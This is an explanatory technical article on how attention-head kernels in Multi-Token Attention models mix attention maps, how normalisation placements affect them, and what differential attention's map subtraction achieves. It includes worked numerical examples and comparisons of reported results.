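# What attention-head kernels reveal about the computations of trained Transformers, and how normalisation changes them

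## What is a head kernel, and how does it differ from an attention map?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and their basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. The network holds one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Only attention layers carry information between positions, while feedforward layers process each position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel with separate weights.

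Some experimental Transformers also contain a head kernel, a small table of learned numbers that mixes the heads with each other. For two heads, the table has four numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, are interested in the kernel because a person can read four numbers at a glance, but not the millions of other weights in the same layer. The meaning of the four numbers depends on what they multiply, which is the result of a calculation inside each head.

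### One head, step by step

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The next words could be "was too tired" or "was too wide", so at this point a useful vector for "it" should contain information about both the chicken and the road. Suppose for simplicity that each of the eight words is one token.

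The head starts from the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

In the original 2017 Transformer, $x_i$ had 512 numbers, and the query, key and value vectors had 64 each. The query represents the position receiving information, the key represents a position as a possible source, and the value holds the information that source supplies.

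To find how much "it" should draw on "chicken", the head takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at "chicken" and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

These scores are the attention logits. The division keeps them from growing so large that training becomes unstable. The word "it" has eight logits, one for itself and one for each earlier word. A mask sets the logits of later words to minus infinity, because a model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word.

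Softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

With invented logits of 3 for "chicken", 3 for "road", 1 for "it" and 0 for the other five words, the weights are 0.42 for "chicken", 0.42 for "road", 0.06 for "it" and 0.02 for each of the others. These eight weights form one row of the attention map $A$, which has a row for every position in the text. Saying that a head "attends" to a word means only that the weight for that word is high.

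The last steps use the values. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to full length, and adds the result to the vector that was already there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

The vector at "it" now contains some information from "chicken" and some from "road". Every layer adds its output to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

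Textbooks usually describe a layer with several heads as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the result is the same as each head adding its own contribution to the residual stream. So in a standard Transformer, the heads of a layer do not affect one another while they run.

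### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

Two pairs of matrices in these formulas always occur together. Writing out the logit gives $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_k}$, so only the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ matters for where the head attends. In the output the value and output weights appear only as $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole head in this way:

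$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they write these products in the opposite order. In the 2017 model, both products are 512 by 512, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. A head can therefore use and change only a small part of the residual stream.

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it adds when it attends there. To justify treating the two separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model, storing every attention map, then running the model again with those maps held fixed. Ignoring normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens.

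The separation also limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model, a single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". Its OV matrix links "keep" to both endings, and the current word does not affect that link. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their small models.

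### Mixing the maps of two heads

In *Interleaved Head Attention*, Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of interaction between heads as a basic limitation, since a layer with $H$ heads yields exactly $H$ independent maps. In *Multi-Token Attention*, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) give the example of a model that has to find the sentence mentioning both Alice and a rabbit. One head can locate "Alice" and another "rabbit", but standard attention has no step that compares the two maps to find where the words occur together.

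Their remedy for heads is the head kernel. They divide the heads of a layer into groups, here of two, and after the softmax they replace the two maps with weighted sums:

$$A^1_{\text{new}} = w_{11}A^1 + w_{12}A^2, \qquad A^2_{\text{new}} = w_{21}A^1 + w_{22}A^2$$

The four numbers $w_{11}, w_{12}, w_{21}, w_{22}$ are the kernel. Training sets them along with all the other weights, and they stay fixed afterwards.

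In the earlier example, head 1's row for "it" has weights of 0.42 for "chicken", 0.42 for "road" and 0.16 for all the other words together. Suppose head 2 attends mostly to "road", with corresponding weights of 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16. If the first row of the kernel is (1, −0.5), the new row for head 1 is 0.40 for "chicken", 0.02 for "road" and 0.08 for the rest, so mixing removes almost all the weight on "road". Another sentence would produce different attention maps, but the kernel would still combine them using 1 and −0.5.

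The main difference is that an attention map belongs to one text and grows with it, whereas the kernel belongs to the model and has four numbers whatever the text or its length. For eight tokens, the map has 36 weights that the mask leaves free, and for 2,048 tokens it has about 2.1 million. The kernel can show that one map always counts against another, but it cannot show which words get the most weight in either map.

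The new map also loses a property of the old one. Each row of $A^1$ and $A^2$ sums to 1, so each row of $A^1_{\text{new}}$ sums to $w_{11} + w_{12}$, which is 0.5 in the example, and single weights in it can be negative. It is no longer a set of proportions. Golovneva and colleagues also tried the kernel on the logits,

$$\hat{A}^1_{\text{new}} = w_{11}\hat{A}^1 + w_{12}\hat{A}^2, \qquad \hat{A}^2_{\text{new}} = w_{21}\hat{A}^1 + w_{22}\hat{A}^2,$$

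and in that version the softmax comes afterwards, so the rows sum to 1 again and no weight is negative. The same four numbers would then mean something else. Their main models apply the head kernel after the softmax.

Because the new map 1 multiplies the values of head 1, a negative $w_{12}$ subtracts head 1's own values at the places where head 2 attends, rather than subtracting the output of head 2.

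Head kernels add very few parameters to a model. The main model of Golovneva and colleagues has about 877 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 heads. Grouping the heads in pairs gives 192 kernels of four numbers each, or 768 numbers in total. Trained kernels often follow simple patterns, such as keeping a head's own map and rescaling it, or subtracting the other head's map.

The same model has a second kind of table, the key-query kernel. This learned convolution filter mixes a single head's logits across the current query, the five queries before it, and eleven neighbouring keys, whereas a head kernel mixes different heads at one position.

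"Kernel" here means a small table of mixing weights, as in image processing. It is unrelated to the similarity functions used in kernel methods in statistics, and to GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors.

Talking-Heads Attention, an older design from 2020, combines all the heads in a layer rather than just pairs. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as two square tables over those heads, one for the logits and one for the maps after softmax. With 16 heads, each table has 256 entries. The same paper reports that with small learning rates, even an enhanced version of the design effectively reverts to ordinary separate heads, so a model can contain a kernel but barely use it.

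### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale vectors at several points, mainly to keep training stable. Layer normalisation takes one vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2}$$

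The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ then stretch and shift each entry, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Many recent models use a simpler form, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. *SwiftQK* (2026) gives it with the small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = \epsilon = 0$, layer normalisation maps the vector (3, 1, −1, 5), which has mean 2 and standard deviation about 2.24, to roughly (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). RMSNorm divides the same vector by its root mean square, 3, to give roughly (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Doubling the original vector would change neither result, which matters for any kernel whose output goes straight into a normalisation.

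Four positions matter when reading heads. In the table, $N$ stands for either formula, $f$ for an attention or feedforward layer, and $U$ for the matrix that turns the final vector into next-token scores.

| Position | Expression | What it rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Before a layer | $x + f(N(x))$ | The layer's input; the residual stream itself keeps its size |
| On queries and keys | $N(q_i)\cdot N(k_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$ | The two vectors behind each logit |
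| On each head's output | $N\big(\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\big)$ | One head's result, before it joins the others |
| Before the final prediction | $N(x)\,U$ | The finished residual stream |

The first of these, pre-norm, is the current standard. The original Transformer instead normalised after the addition, as $N(x + f(x))$, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes the change to exploding gradients, which made training unstable. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that deep pre-norm models still have this problem, so some newer models normalise both the input and the output of a layer, which is called Peri-LN. The same paper counts OLMo 2, an open model, as Peri-LN, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) gives OLMo 2's formula as $x + N(f(x))$, which does not normalise the input.

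QK-Norm, the normalisation of queries and keys, can use one scale for all the heads in a layer or a separate scale for each head. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the per-head form with RMSNorm. Before the learned factors $\gamma$ are applied, this form gives each query and key vector a length of $\sqrt{d_k}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for a head of 64 dimensions.

Normalising each head's output separately is rarer. Golovneva and colleagues do this after applying the head kernel, with an extra factor that depends on the layer's depth. They call it group normalisation, and they also trained models without it.

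### Models without a kernel

Most language models have no head kernel. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues published designs up to late November 2026, and none of its 2026 entries lists a learned table over attention maps. The closest designs are a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies and the small Olala v1.0 Mini, which use differential attention to subtract one map from another by design, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which mixes the outputs of its heads.

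One reason is the extra computation and memory required. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores a complete attention map, and *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) lists Talking-Heads as incompatible with it. Golovneva and colleagues had to use unoptimised code. With both of their kernels in use, training speed fell from 54,300 to 11,500 tokens per second and memory use rose from 17.5 to 59.1 gigabytes.

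Ordinary weights can do some of the same mixing anyway. Golovneva and colleagues show this by regrouping the output of two mixed heads according to the original maps, where $H$ now stands for the matrix of all the input vectors:

$$A^1 H\,(w_{11}W_{OV}^1 + w_{21}W_{OV}^2) \;+\; A^2 H\,(w_{12}W_{OV}^1 + w_{22}W_{OV}^2)$$

These are two unmixed heads with altered OV matrices. Each bracket can have twice the rank of a normal OV matrix, so in general an ordinary head of the same size cannot reproduce it. This limit disappears when the two heads share their values, as heads within a group do in grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory. Mixing the maps is then the same as mixing the outputs, so the output weights can absorb the kernel exactly.

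*Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the method in ERNIE 5.5 Flash, deliberately mixes the heads' outputs during training with a learned table. The table starts as the identity, so each head initially passes through unchanged. After training, the method multiplies the table into the output matrix and discards it, which leaves a model with the standard form. The table is mathematically redundant, yet adding it raised average accuracy by 1.19% in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the different course that training takes. The final output matrix contains the mixing, but the original table can't be recovered from it alone, because many different pairs of table and matrix give the same product. Whether or not a model was trained with such a table, evidence of mixing has to come from the QK and OV matrices and from the behaviour of the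 heads.

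## Which kernel patterns did Multi-Token Attention models learn?

Golovneva and colleagues' trained models keep their kernels, so researchers can read the mixing weights directly instead of inferring them from the QK and OV matrices. The two recurring patterns in the head kernels are rescaling a head's own attention map and subtracting its partner's. The key-query kernels, which mix one head's scores across neighbouring tokens, are larger and more varied.

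### Design of the models

The main model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Its residual stream has 1,536 numbers at each position, and each query, key and value vector in a head has 96. Golovneva and colleagues trained the model on 105 billion tokens of SlimPajama, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. SlimPajama is a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

Every layer has eight head kernels, one for each pair of heads. Only every fourth layer has key-query kernels, one per head. There are 96 of these in total, each with 6 × 11 = 66 numbers. In those layers, the key-query kernel changes the logits, softmax turns them into attention maps, and the head kernel then mixes the maps.

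If $\ell_{ij}$ is the logit between query $i$ and key $j$, and $\theta$ is the key-query kernel, the new logit is a weighted sum of the logits around it:

$$\ell^{\text{new}}_{ij} = \sum_{i'=0}^{5}\;\sum_{j'=-5}^{5} \theta_{i',j'}\;\ell_{i-i',\,j-j'}$$

The index $i'$ counts back from the current query, and $j'$ covers five keys on either side of key $j$. Some of those keys may come later in the text than the query, so the model sets their logits to zero before the sum and applies the usual mask afterwards. This blocks slightly more than necessary, but it is much simpler to program than an exact mask.

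The whole design adds 9,408 parameters to a plain Transformer's 876,553,728: 6,336 in the key-query kernels, 768 in the head kernels, and 2,304 in the normalisation of each head's output. This increase of about 0.001% is too small to explain any improvement by itself.

### The two-letter search task

Before training large models, Golovneva and colleagues tested the key-query kernel on an artificial task. The model receives up to 50 blocks of random letters, separated by full stops, followed by two question letters. It has to find the one block that contains both. In one example, the sequence begins "hjnvt.qfjgt.whftb.bjtpq" and the question is "pb". The answer is the fourth block, which contains both letters, while the third contains only "b". Depending on the version of the task, the model outputs the whole block, its first letter or its last letter.

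An ordinary head computes each logit from one query and one key, so to pick out the right block in a single step, it must encode both question letters in one query vector. With a key-query kernel that covers two queries, each query needs to represent only one letter, and the kernel adds up the two queries' scores over nearby keys. For blocks of five letters, the kernel spans nine keys, just enough to cover the whole block from any letter in it.

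Adding scores before the softmax has a much stronger effect than adding attention maps after it. Suppose each match adds 3 to the logit. A place with both letters in reach gets 6, and a place with only one gets 3. After the softmax, the first place has $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of the second. If the kernel added the maps after the softmax instead, two equally strong matches would give only twice the weight of one.

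The test models were small, with four layers and two heads. They trained on a million sequences, with three random seeds for each version of the task. With the kernel, the error rate was never above 0.1%. Without it, the error rate averaged 51.6% when the model had to output a whole block of five letters, and 58.4% when it had to output the last letter of a block of eight.

Error rates varied widely between the runs behind these averages. For whole blocks of eight letters, the plain Transformer's mean error was 31.2% with a standard deviation of 50.3. Three runs can produce those figures only if one got about 89% wrong and the other two averaged about 2%. A plain Transformer can therefore learn the task, but it does not do so reliably. One version of the task was easy for it, with an error of 1.3% for the last letter of a five-letter block.

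The task provides no evidence about head kernels, because Golovneva and colleagues left them out of these models.

### Results on ordinary text

The improvement on ordinary text is smaller. Perplexity, the usual measure, is $e$ raised to the model's average prediction loss on text held back from training. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 11 corresponds to the loss from guessing evenly among 11 tokens. Averaged over seven kinds of text, the plain Transformer reached 11.25 and the model with both kinds of kernel reached 11.09. The model with kernels did better on all seven, and two training runs of each model gave almost the same averages. A model with differential attention, which has subtraction built in, reached 11.14 under the same conditions.

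Most of the gain seems to depend on the head kernels. In a later set of comparisons, a model with per-head normalisation and key-query kernels, but no head kernels, reached 11.23. Adding head kernels after the softmax, 768 numbers in total, lowered this to 11.09. That drop of 0.14 compares with a total difference of 0.16 from the plain Transformer. Placing the head kernels before the softmax instead gave almost the same result, 11.10, even though the same four numbers are then used in a quite different computation.

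The benefit is larger when a model has to find specific information in a long text. Golovneva and colleagues hid short facts, such as the "magic number" of a city, in unrelated text and then asked for them. With six facts hidden in 2,000 tokens, the plain Transformer retrieved 44.7% and the model with kernels retrieved 63.0%. Kernels also lowered perplexity from 17.6 to 13.6 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context. They raised the average score on nine standard benchmarks only from 43.7 to 44.4.

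Head mixing has had less success elsewhere. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* describes models based on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each trained on 500 billion tokens. A variant with learned mixing between heads but no per-head normalisation behaved almost exactly like a plain Transformer. The Multi-Token Attention model without that normalisation still improved on its baseline, with a score of 11.16.

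However, the Llama-based variant mixes the heads' keys and values, not their attention maps. The paper treats mixing values as equivalent to mixing maps, which is not true in general. A head that uses a mix of several heads' values still has an OV matrix of ordinary rank, whereas mixing the maps of two heads can double that rank. The variant's failure is a reason to doubt that any form of head mixing will help, but it does not directly test head kernels.

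### Patterns in the key-query kernels

Many key-query kernels hardly change the attention logits. Each has a value near 1 for the current query and key and values near 0 everywhere else, so a head with such a kernel works much like an ordinary head.

Other kernels have their large values along a diagonal. A diagonal kernel compares the current token with a candidate token, the previous token with the one before the candidate, and so on, and adds up the results:

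$$\ell^{\text{new}}_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{5} \theta_{k,k}\;\ell_{i-k,\,j-k}$$

The sum is large when a sequence of recent words matches a sequence earlier in the text. Suppose the text ends with "magic number of San Francisco is", each word is one token, and every matching pair adds 2 to the logit. An earlier sentence with the same six words scores 12. A sentence about Los Angeles matches only four of the words and scores 8, so after the softmax it gets about 1/55 as much weight as the first. An ordinary head that only matched "is" with "is" would give both sentences the same weight.

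Golovneva and colleagues show one diagonal kernel and the attention map it produced on the hidden-fact test. The highest attention weights fall on the sentence about the right city. This is the paper's best evidence that a kernel's shape corresponds to what its head does, because it pairs the kernel's fixed weights with an attention map from an actual text.

A third pattern, which Multi-Token Attention compares to priming and illustrates with head 5 in layer 7, has positive values for the same key across several queries. If the preceding words attended strongly to "rabbit", the kernel carries part of those scores forward, so the current word attends more to "rabbit" too. This favours a token that has been relevant for several words in a row over one that has only just become relevant.

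Edge-detecting kernels compare the scores of neighbouring keys to amplify the first or last token in a run of high-scoring tokens. The simplest one subtracts the previous key's score from the current one. Applied to scores of 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0, it gives 0, 3, 0, 0 and −3, so only the start of the run has a positive score. Subtracting the next key's score instead would pick out the end. Golovneva and colleagues identify two heads in layer 15 as edge detectors. Such a head could mark where a name or phrase begins, but they don't report what these two heads attend to in real text.

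The names "priming" and "edge detection" describe the kernels' arithmetic. They are plausible guesses about function, but a kernel's effect also depends on the logits it receives, which depend on the head's QK matrix and the text. For example, an edge-detecting kernel has no edges to detect if the head's scores never form runs. The patterns seem fairly robust, since models with smaller and larger key-query kernels developed similar ones.

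### Scaling and contrast in the head kernels

A head kernel has only four numbers, so fewer patterns are possible. One common pattern is identity with scaling, in which the off-diagonal values are close to zero and each head keeps its own map at a different strength. Another is contrast, in which a row has one positive and one negative value.

To see what each does, suppose two heads attend to the same three tokens with the weights below. The last two lines give the new map for head 1 under two possible first rows of the kernel, $(w_{11}, w_{12})$.

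| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, $A^1$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Head 2, $A^2$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scaling, row (1.5, 0) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Contrast, row (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.5 |

Scaling leaves the proportions of the map at 6 to 3 to 1, so the head's output vector points in the same direction but is one and a half times as long. A plain Transformer can do the same by making the head's output weights one and a half times as large. The scaling pattern therefore adds a separate number that controls how strongly the head contributes to the residual stream, but no new computation.

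Contrast changes the proportions. Token 1 had twice the weight of token 2 and now has more than three times as much, because head 2 attends less to token 1 than to token 2. Token 3 ends up with a negative weight, which an ordinary attention map cannot produce. The head now subtracts a multiple of token 3's value rather than ignoring it, as it would with a weight of zero.

With the row (1, −0.5), a token's weight turns negative when head 2 attends to it more than twice as strongly as head 1 does. The kernel fixes this threshold, while the tokens that cross it vary from text to text. A coefficient of −0.2 would have made token 3's weight exactly zero in this example, but might not do so for any token in another sentence.

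The sums in the last column are $w_{11} + w_{12}$, as they always are when mixing comes after the softmax. This row sum multiplies whatever part of the values all the tokens share. If the three value vectors are replaced with the single numbers 10, 4 and 2, Head 1's original map gives an output of 7.4, the scaled map 11.1, and the contrastive map 5.3. Adding 10 to every value leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but raises the three outputs by 10, 15 and 5, which is 10 times each row sum. Scaling therefore amplifies the shared part of the values along with everything else, while this contrastive row halves it. A row of (1, −1), whose sum is zero, would remove the shared part and leave only differences between tokens.

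A row's sum alone does not identify the pattern. The row (0.5, 0) has the same sum as (1, −0.5), but it only weakens the head's map and never produces a negative weight. Identifying the pattern requires the individual entries of both rows. For example, the kernel with rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) subtracts half of head 2's map from head 1's and leaves head 2's unchanged.

*Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* shows in an appendix that differential attention without per-head normalisation is the same as a head kernel in which both rows are (1, −λ), where λ is a learned number. Both heads then use the same subtracted map. Multi-Token Attention doesn't require this form, or even a negative entry. A row could equally be (0.5, 0.5), which would average the two maps. Because these kernels were free to take any values, contrast in them is more informative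 about training than contrast in a model built to subtract.

### How common are these patterns?

It is much less clear how often training produced contrast. Golovneva and colleagues call it common but give no count, and they don't say how small off-diagonal values must be for a kernel to count as identity with scaling. Their figure of individual head kernels covers only the first three layers, or 24 of the 192 kernels. Heads in early and late layers often have different functions, so the first three layers may not be typical of the other 21. The evidence for the key-query kernels is more complete because separate figures show all six layers that contain them.

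Two further figures cover the head kernels in every layer, but only as averages over the pairs. One shows the average diagonal value, which grows with depth when the model has no per-head normalisation. The other shows the average ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal values. These averages can hide the patterns in individual pairs. If the ratio keeps its sign, one pair at +0.5 and another at −0.5 average to zero, the same as two pairs that do not mix.

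The paper also doesn't measure what a contrastive kernel contributes. Its comparisons add or remove a whole type of kernel throughout the model, so the drop from 11.23 to 11.09 reflects the effect of all the head kernels together, including any that only rescale. Setting only the negative entries to zero in a trained model and measuring how its predictions change would be a more direct test of whether subtraction matters.

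### The later version of the paper

Golovneva and colleagues revised the paper for the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. The main model in the new version mixes all 16 heads of a layer together, both before and after the softmax, and uses a learned gate to control the strength of the heads' output. Average perplexity falls to about 10.9.

This improvement makes the kernels much harder to interpret, because each row now covers 16 maps and can add or subtract them in many combinations. To illustrate the head patterns, the revised paper still shows the first three layers of a model with paired heads, and it describes scaling and contrast as before. Both patterns were therefore found in pairs of heads, although the paper's tests show that models predict text better with larger groups.

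The revision also describes adding kernels to models already trained without them. The kernels start as the identity, so they change nothing until further training adjusts them. Golovneva and colleagues added kernels to three of Meta's Llama 3 models, trained them on 5.3 billion more tokens, and gave unmodified copies the same extra training. Perplexity was slightly lower with the kernels in every case: 10.46 against 10.53 for the one-billion-parameter model, 8.89 against 8.93 for the three-billion one, and 8.48 against 8.53 for the eight-billion one. They published no kernels from these models, so it is unknown whether heads that had learned to work separately began to subtract one another's attention maps.

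## What does subtracting one attention map from another achieve?

Golovneva and colleagues found contrastive rows in their head kernels but did not test what the subtraction contributes. Models that subtract in every head give better evidence, because researchers can compare them with plain Transformers of the same size. The main design of this kind, differential attention, dates from October 2024.

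### What softmax cannot do

Softmax weights are always positive, so every token that the mask leaves visible gets some weight. In *ZeroS Linear Attention*, Lu (2025) points out that mechanisms that imitate softmax with less computation also have strictly positive weights, so a head can only blend values, not subtract one from another.

In a long text, the small weights on irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose one relevant token has a logit of 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have logits of 0. The relevant token gets 148 times the weight of any other, but only 13% of the total. To give it 99%, the head would need to raise its logit to about 11.5.

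### Differential attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) calls the weight on irrelevant text "attention noise". To remove it, each head computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, subtracts a multiple of the second map from the first, and applies the result to a single set of values:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

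Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d$ is the length of one query. All the heads in a layer share the number $\lambda$, which is learned during training and fixed afterwards. Its starting value is 0.2 in the first layer and approaches 0.8 in deep layers. The model has half as many heads as a plain Transformer, each with values twice as wide, so the total size stays the same.

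The paper compares the method to noise-cancelling headphones and to differential amplifiers, circuits that output the difference between two signals so that interference common to both drops out. For example, suppose a text has one relevant token and seven irrelevant ones. Map 1 gives the relevant token a weight of 0.30 and each of the others 0.10. Map 2 gives them 0.02 and 0.14. The result depends on $\lambda$:

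| $\lambda$ | Relevant token | Each irrelevant token | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.030 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.282 | −0.026 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0.7$ the irrelevant tokens almost disappear, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. At 0.9 they have negative weights, so the head subtracts their values from its output. Exact cancellation requires map 1 to be the same multiple of map 2 at every irrelevant token, and $\lambda$ to equal that multiple. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether a trained model comes close to exact cancellation or uses the negative weights.

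Differential attention improves predictions. In the paper's tests on models with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the prediction loss from 3.087 to 3.062. A plain Transformer with fewer, wider heads and per-head normalisation reached 3.086, so those changes alone explain almost none of the gain. Curves fitted to models of several sizes suggest that a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches a plain one with 11 billion.

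The gains were larger in retrieval. When models had to answer a question about two of six facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens, a three-billion-parameter differential model was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for its plain counterpart. When the answer came at the end of the text, the differential model's normalised attention was 0.40 on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for the plain model.

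These figures fit the noise-cancelling account but do not prove it. A total of 0.01 could come from many weights near zero, or, if the sum keeps their signs, from positive and negative weights that offset each other.

### Cancelled noise or negative weights?

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own model on similar data because the original model's weights were not public. They compared the two maps in each head using correlation and two measures of distance. The maps were very similar overall, but much less so on the 5% of tokens with the most attention. The subtraction therefore tends to remove the weight the maps share on less important tokens and keep their differences on important ones, which supports the idea of selective cancelling.

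Measurements of the same model contradict the claim that subtraction makes attention sparse. Kong and colleagues found fewer weights close to zero than in a standard Transformer, except in the bottom layers. They also found higher entropy, which means the weight was spread more evenly across tokens. They calculated entropy from absolute values so that negative weights counted too. A substantial fraction of tokens had negative weights, and the relative size of these weights generally increased in higher layers.

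Both sets of findings can be true, since two maps can be similar without being exact multiples of each other. Subtraction then turns most of the shared weights into small positive or negative numbers rather than zeros. The differential model also uses much smaller logits. *Differential Transformer* reports a maximum of 38.8, compared with 318.0 in the plain model. Smaller logits usually make a softmax map flatter, so the result of subtraction may be sharper than either original map but still less concentrated than the attention in an ordinary head.

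The inventors' later paper, *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is more modest and describes the sparsity as comparable to the baseline's, achieved with smaller logits.

Kong and colleagues argue that the negative weights themselves are useful. An ordinary head that attends to a misleading word needs its OV matrix to filter out the unwanted information, whereas a signed map can mark the word as counting against the prediction. In one of their examples, the model has to name the person who receives something, and the differential head gives a negative weight to the giver. Another example involves sarcasm, where the literal reading is misleading. These selected examples show that negative weights occur in sensible places, but they don't show how much the weights improve predictions.

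Their model's heads also duplicated one another less. Their attention maps and outputs were less alike, and they contributed more evenly to the model's predictions. Giving a plain Transformer fewer, wider heads did not have this effect, so the smaller number of heads does not explain it. Kong and colleagues hypothesise that subtraction lets each head form a wider range of attention maps.

Part of the benefit seems to come during training. Holding $\lambda$ fixed instead of letting the model learn it made training unstable and the loss worse. With a learned $\lambda$, the loss surface had a more favourable shape than a plain Transformer's, but fixing $\lambda$ removed most of that advantage. The starting value matters much less. In the original paper's tests, starting $\lambda$ at 0.8 or 0.5 in every layer gave losses of 3.065 and 3.066, close to the default's 3.062.

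Kong and colleagues then tried to bring the benefits to existing models with a method called DEX. It leaves the single softmax map in place and subtracts a learned projection of the head's output $O$ from the output itself:

$$O' = O - \lambda\,O\,W_D = O\,(I - \lambda W_D)$$

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DEX raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 61.5. About 2.4 of DEX's 4 points come from one benchmark on resolving pronouns, where the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5. Accuracy at finding hidden facts rose from 66.9% to 78.3%.

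These results are weak evidence for the value of subtracting maps. The right-hand side of the formula shows that DEX only changes the head's OV matrix, and no token can receive a negative weight. The gains must come from something other than signed attention, possibly from how the extra matrix alters training, as with the redundant mixing table in Virtual Head Attention.

### Evidence from other designs

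If differential attention works mainly by removing small weights, it should help less in a model that already sets them to zero. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* by replacing softmax with a threshold that rises with text length. Scores below the threshold get a weight of exactly zero, and scores above it get a weight equal to the square of the excess. Their full design computes two attention maps this way and subtracts one from the other.

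| Attention method | Validation loss | Weights exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.1196 | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, one map | 3.1657 | 94% |
| Fixed threshold, with subtraction | 3.1294 | 96% |
| Rising threshold, one map | 3.1320 | 92% |
| Rising threshold, with subtraction | 3.1190 | 99% |

Subtraction lowered the loss for both kinds of threshold, even though more than 90% of the weights were already zero, so it does more than remove the small weights that softmax leaves everywhere. The benefit could still come from cancelling some of the remaining irrelevant matches, so the result does not fully distinguish between the two explanations.

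The paper's mathematical analysis gives a reason to doubt that cancelling errors matters much here. Subtraction can only cancel errors that appear in both maps. An irrelevant token that passes the threshold only in map 1 stays in the result, and one that passes only in map 2 gets a negative weight. If the errors in the two maps are independent, the expected number of irrelevant tokens that pass in both falls towards zero as the text grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real maps may be related, in which case cancelling matters more.

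These models had only 162 million parameters, and the full design's advantage over softmax was negligible. The paper lists a loss of 3.1941 for standard differential attention, which is worse than softmax and the same as an unrelated method's loss. This figure may be a copying error, since the text calls differential attention the strongest baseline.

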